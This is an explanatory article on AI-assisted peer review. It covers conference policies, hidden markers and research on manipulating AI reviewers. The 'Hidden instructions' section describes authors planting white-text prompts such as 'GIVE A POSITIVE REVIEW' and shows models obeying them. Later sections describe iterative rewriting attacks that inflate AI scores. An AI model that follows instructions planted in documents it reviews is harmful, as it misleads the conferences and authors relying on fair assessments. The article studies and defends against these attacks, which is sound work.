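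Conferences differ widely in their rules on reviewers' use of AI. In 2026 the computer vision conference CVPR banned AI-written reviews, while ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI. ICML, a machine learning conference, let authors and reviewers choose between no AI and limited AI help. NeurIPS designed a trial that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked.

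Many reviewers already use AI unofficially. Pangram, which makes an AI-writing detector, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and 43% as entirely human. Such detectors make mistakes, but ICML found more direct evidence by putting hidden markers in the papers it sent to reviewers. About 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule the reviewers had accepted, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

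### Hidden instructions

Authors have hidden text in papers too. In July 2025 the psychologist Zhicheng Lin searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review, for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW." *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports 18 manuscripts with instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave a detailed outline for the review, which listed strengths to praise and allowed only minor criticisms, such as the formatting of figures. The true number is probably higher, because authors can delete such text before posting a paper publicly.

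Some people defended the instructions as traps for careless reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin disagrees because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. All 18 manuscripts asked for favorable treatment, and an author who got a glowing review would have little reason to report it. Lin doesn't assume that every author meant to deceive, since the nearly identical wording suggests that some simply copied it.

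ICML's markers come closer to a real trap because they reveal that a reviewer used AI but contain no request for a better verdict. In tests of this method, hidden text prompted a model to include a randomly chosen citation in its review, and the citation appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews on average.

The instructions that authors used don't always work. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one by adding it to two papers that ICLR had rejected, then asking GPT-4o for five reviews of each version. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses. The instruction had little room to help because GPT-4o already rated both rejected papers highly, which is itself a problem for anyone using GPT-4o to decide which papers to accept.

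*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the instructions from Lin's audit on 100 ICLR papers. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| AI reviewer | No instruction | Positive review only | Positive review and acceptance | Detailed outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
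| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The shortest instruction hardly affected GPT-5 or Gemini, but the combined one raised DeepSeek's scores almost to the maximum. Asking the AI reviewer to look for hidden instructions greatly reduced their effect, though attackers who knew about this defense could partly get around it. White text works only if the software extracts the text from the file, because a model that sees images of the pages can't read it.

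### Raising scores by rewriting

Authors can also raise AI scores without hidden prompts. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had an AI agent rewrite more than 500 papers in up to eight rounds. The agent could reframe the abstract, introduction, discussion and account of earlier research, and rephrase the methods, but it couldn't change the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. An AI reviewer assessed each new version, and the agent used the criticisms to plan the next one. The agent kept a revision only if it improved the reviews.

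The researchers counted an attack as successful if the paper's average score rose by at least one point out of ten. Averaged over three reviewer models, the attack succeeded on 75.1% of papers and raised scores by 1.21 points. The success rate ranged from 58% with GPT-5 mini to 87% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the gain could be luck, because the attack kept the highest-scoring of several versions. But repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of at most 0.28, so picking the best of eight would add only about 0.4 points by chance.

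Reframing a paper worked better than polishing its sentences. In one example, the AI reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. After the agent described them as "complementary data regimes," the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength, although a milder form of the criticism remained. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6. Part of this rise may have been fair, because the agent also added an analysis of how much computation the method needs, which the reviewer had noted was missing. The AI reviewers didn't ignore the science altogether, since gains usually leveled off at scores of 5 to 5.5 for papers with serious gaps in their experiments.

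Baumann, Pei and colleagues tried a simpler attack that costs about 25 cents per paper. A model rewrote each paper once, using an AI review of it. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewers, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points without any new experiments. Some rewrites did change the scientific claims, however, by adding interpretations that the results didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another.

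Yang, Sha and colleagues tested this one-pass method on some of their own papers. It raised scores by 0.25 to 0.33 points, while their attack raised them by 1.02 to 1.53. Repeated testing apparently matters more than access to a good writing model.

Rewriting only the abstract can change an AI reviewer's verdict on the whole paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the abstracts of 80 rejected papers, changing about 3.5% of the text. With the best of three rewriting strategies, about 38% of papers got significantly higher scores. Trying three strategies would produce a significant rise by chance for at most about 14% of papers, so most of the effect is probably real. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, which is hard to justify when only the abstract has changed.

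### Smaller effects on newer models

Newer models seem harder to influence with a single rewrite. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR papers to sound stronger in six ways at once, such as by emphasizing novelty and favorable comparisons. Five AI reviewers then scored them. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. A second rewrite based on an AI review did no better than one made without the review. Unlike the agent in Yang, Sha and colleagues' study, this procedure kept the second version even if it scored worse, so it doesn't show how well newer models resist an author who keeps revising and saves only the improvements.

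Li, Wang and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that initially scored low and lower the scores of those that scored high. Much of this pattern is probably due to chance, as in the audit of AI essay markers, because each reviewer read most versions only once per prompt. The average score of the lowest-scoring papers rose even after rewrites meant to make them less impressive.

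Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolated the effect of confident wording. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers, then compared the scores that six AI reviewers gave them. All six favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of papers and only the cautious version of 3%.

This is mainly a penalty for caution. The cautious versions scored below the originals with all six reviewers, but the confident ones scored significantly above the originals with only two. The cautious versions also contained an unusual amount of hedging, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Some hedges change the claim itself. Saying that a method is "seeking to preserve" a paper's content is a weaker claim than saying that it does preserve it, so a lower score isn't always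 a mistake. But a conference that used these scores would give authors a reason to remove honest caveats.

### Why rewriting is harder to police

A conference can ban hidden instructions and find many of them by comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page. That comparison can't detect rewriting, which hides no text, and most conferences allow authors to use AI to improve their writing. The same edit can also be honest or misleading depending on the paper. For example, a new paragraph about earlier research might correct a reviewer's misunderstanding or exaggerate how original the work is, and only someone who knows that research can tell which.

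Li, Wang and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the AI reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The prompt lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points, but it didn't consistently reduce the effect of rewriting a paper on its score. Yang, Sha and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers should judge soundness from the methods and results before considering the writing, but they haven't tested this.

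Evidence from outside the paper may help more. Wang, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which giving auditors a study's code and records raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rewriting the introduction can't fix a faulty experiment, though a dishonest author could falsify the records too.

### Whether presentation sways human reviewers too

Human reviewers also respond to presentation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary experimental evidence that researchers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. In their own tests, AI reviewers scored versions with native-like and non-native-like English almost the same, as long as the grammar was correct. AI reviewers may therefore be fairer than people in this respect, although the two experiments used different texts. In a study included in Wang, Li and colleagues' survey, experts also often preferred papers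 that an AI system had rewritten without changing the core science. So higher AI scores after rewriting don't always reflect a weakness peculiar to AI.

The most direct comparison that Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite is a 2026 study by Kousha and Thelwall, who found that length and linguistic complexity were more strongly related to ChatGPT's evaluations than to experts' in many fields. But longer papers may also differ in quality, so the study can't establish how rewriting a paper would change ChatGPT's or experts' evaluations. *Review Arcade*, in which automated rewriting raised the AI score of 36% of papers, recommends having human reviewers judge both the original and edited versions. Using different reviewers for each version would prevent them from recognizing the paper from an earlier reading.

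Even if people are equally easy to sway, AI reviewers could still make the problem worse. Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases partly cancel out because the reviewers differ, whereas AI models tend to share theirs. People share some preferences too, but an author can't test a draft on the anonymous reviewers who will later judge it. With AI, the author may not even need to know which model a reviewer uses, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting abstracts to raise one model's scores also raised other models' scores, though less often.
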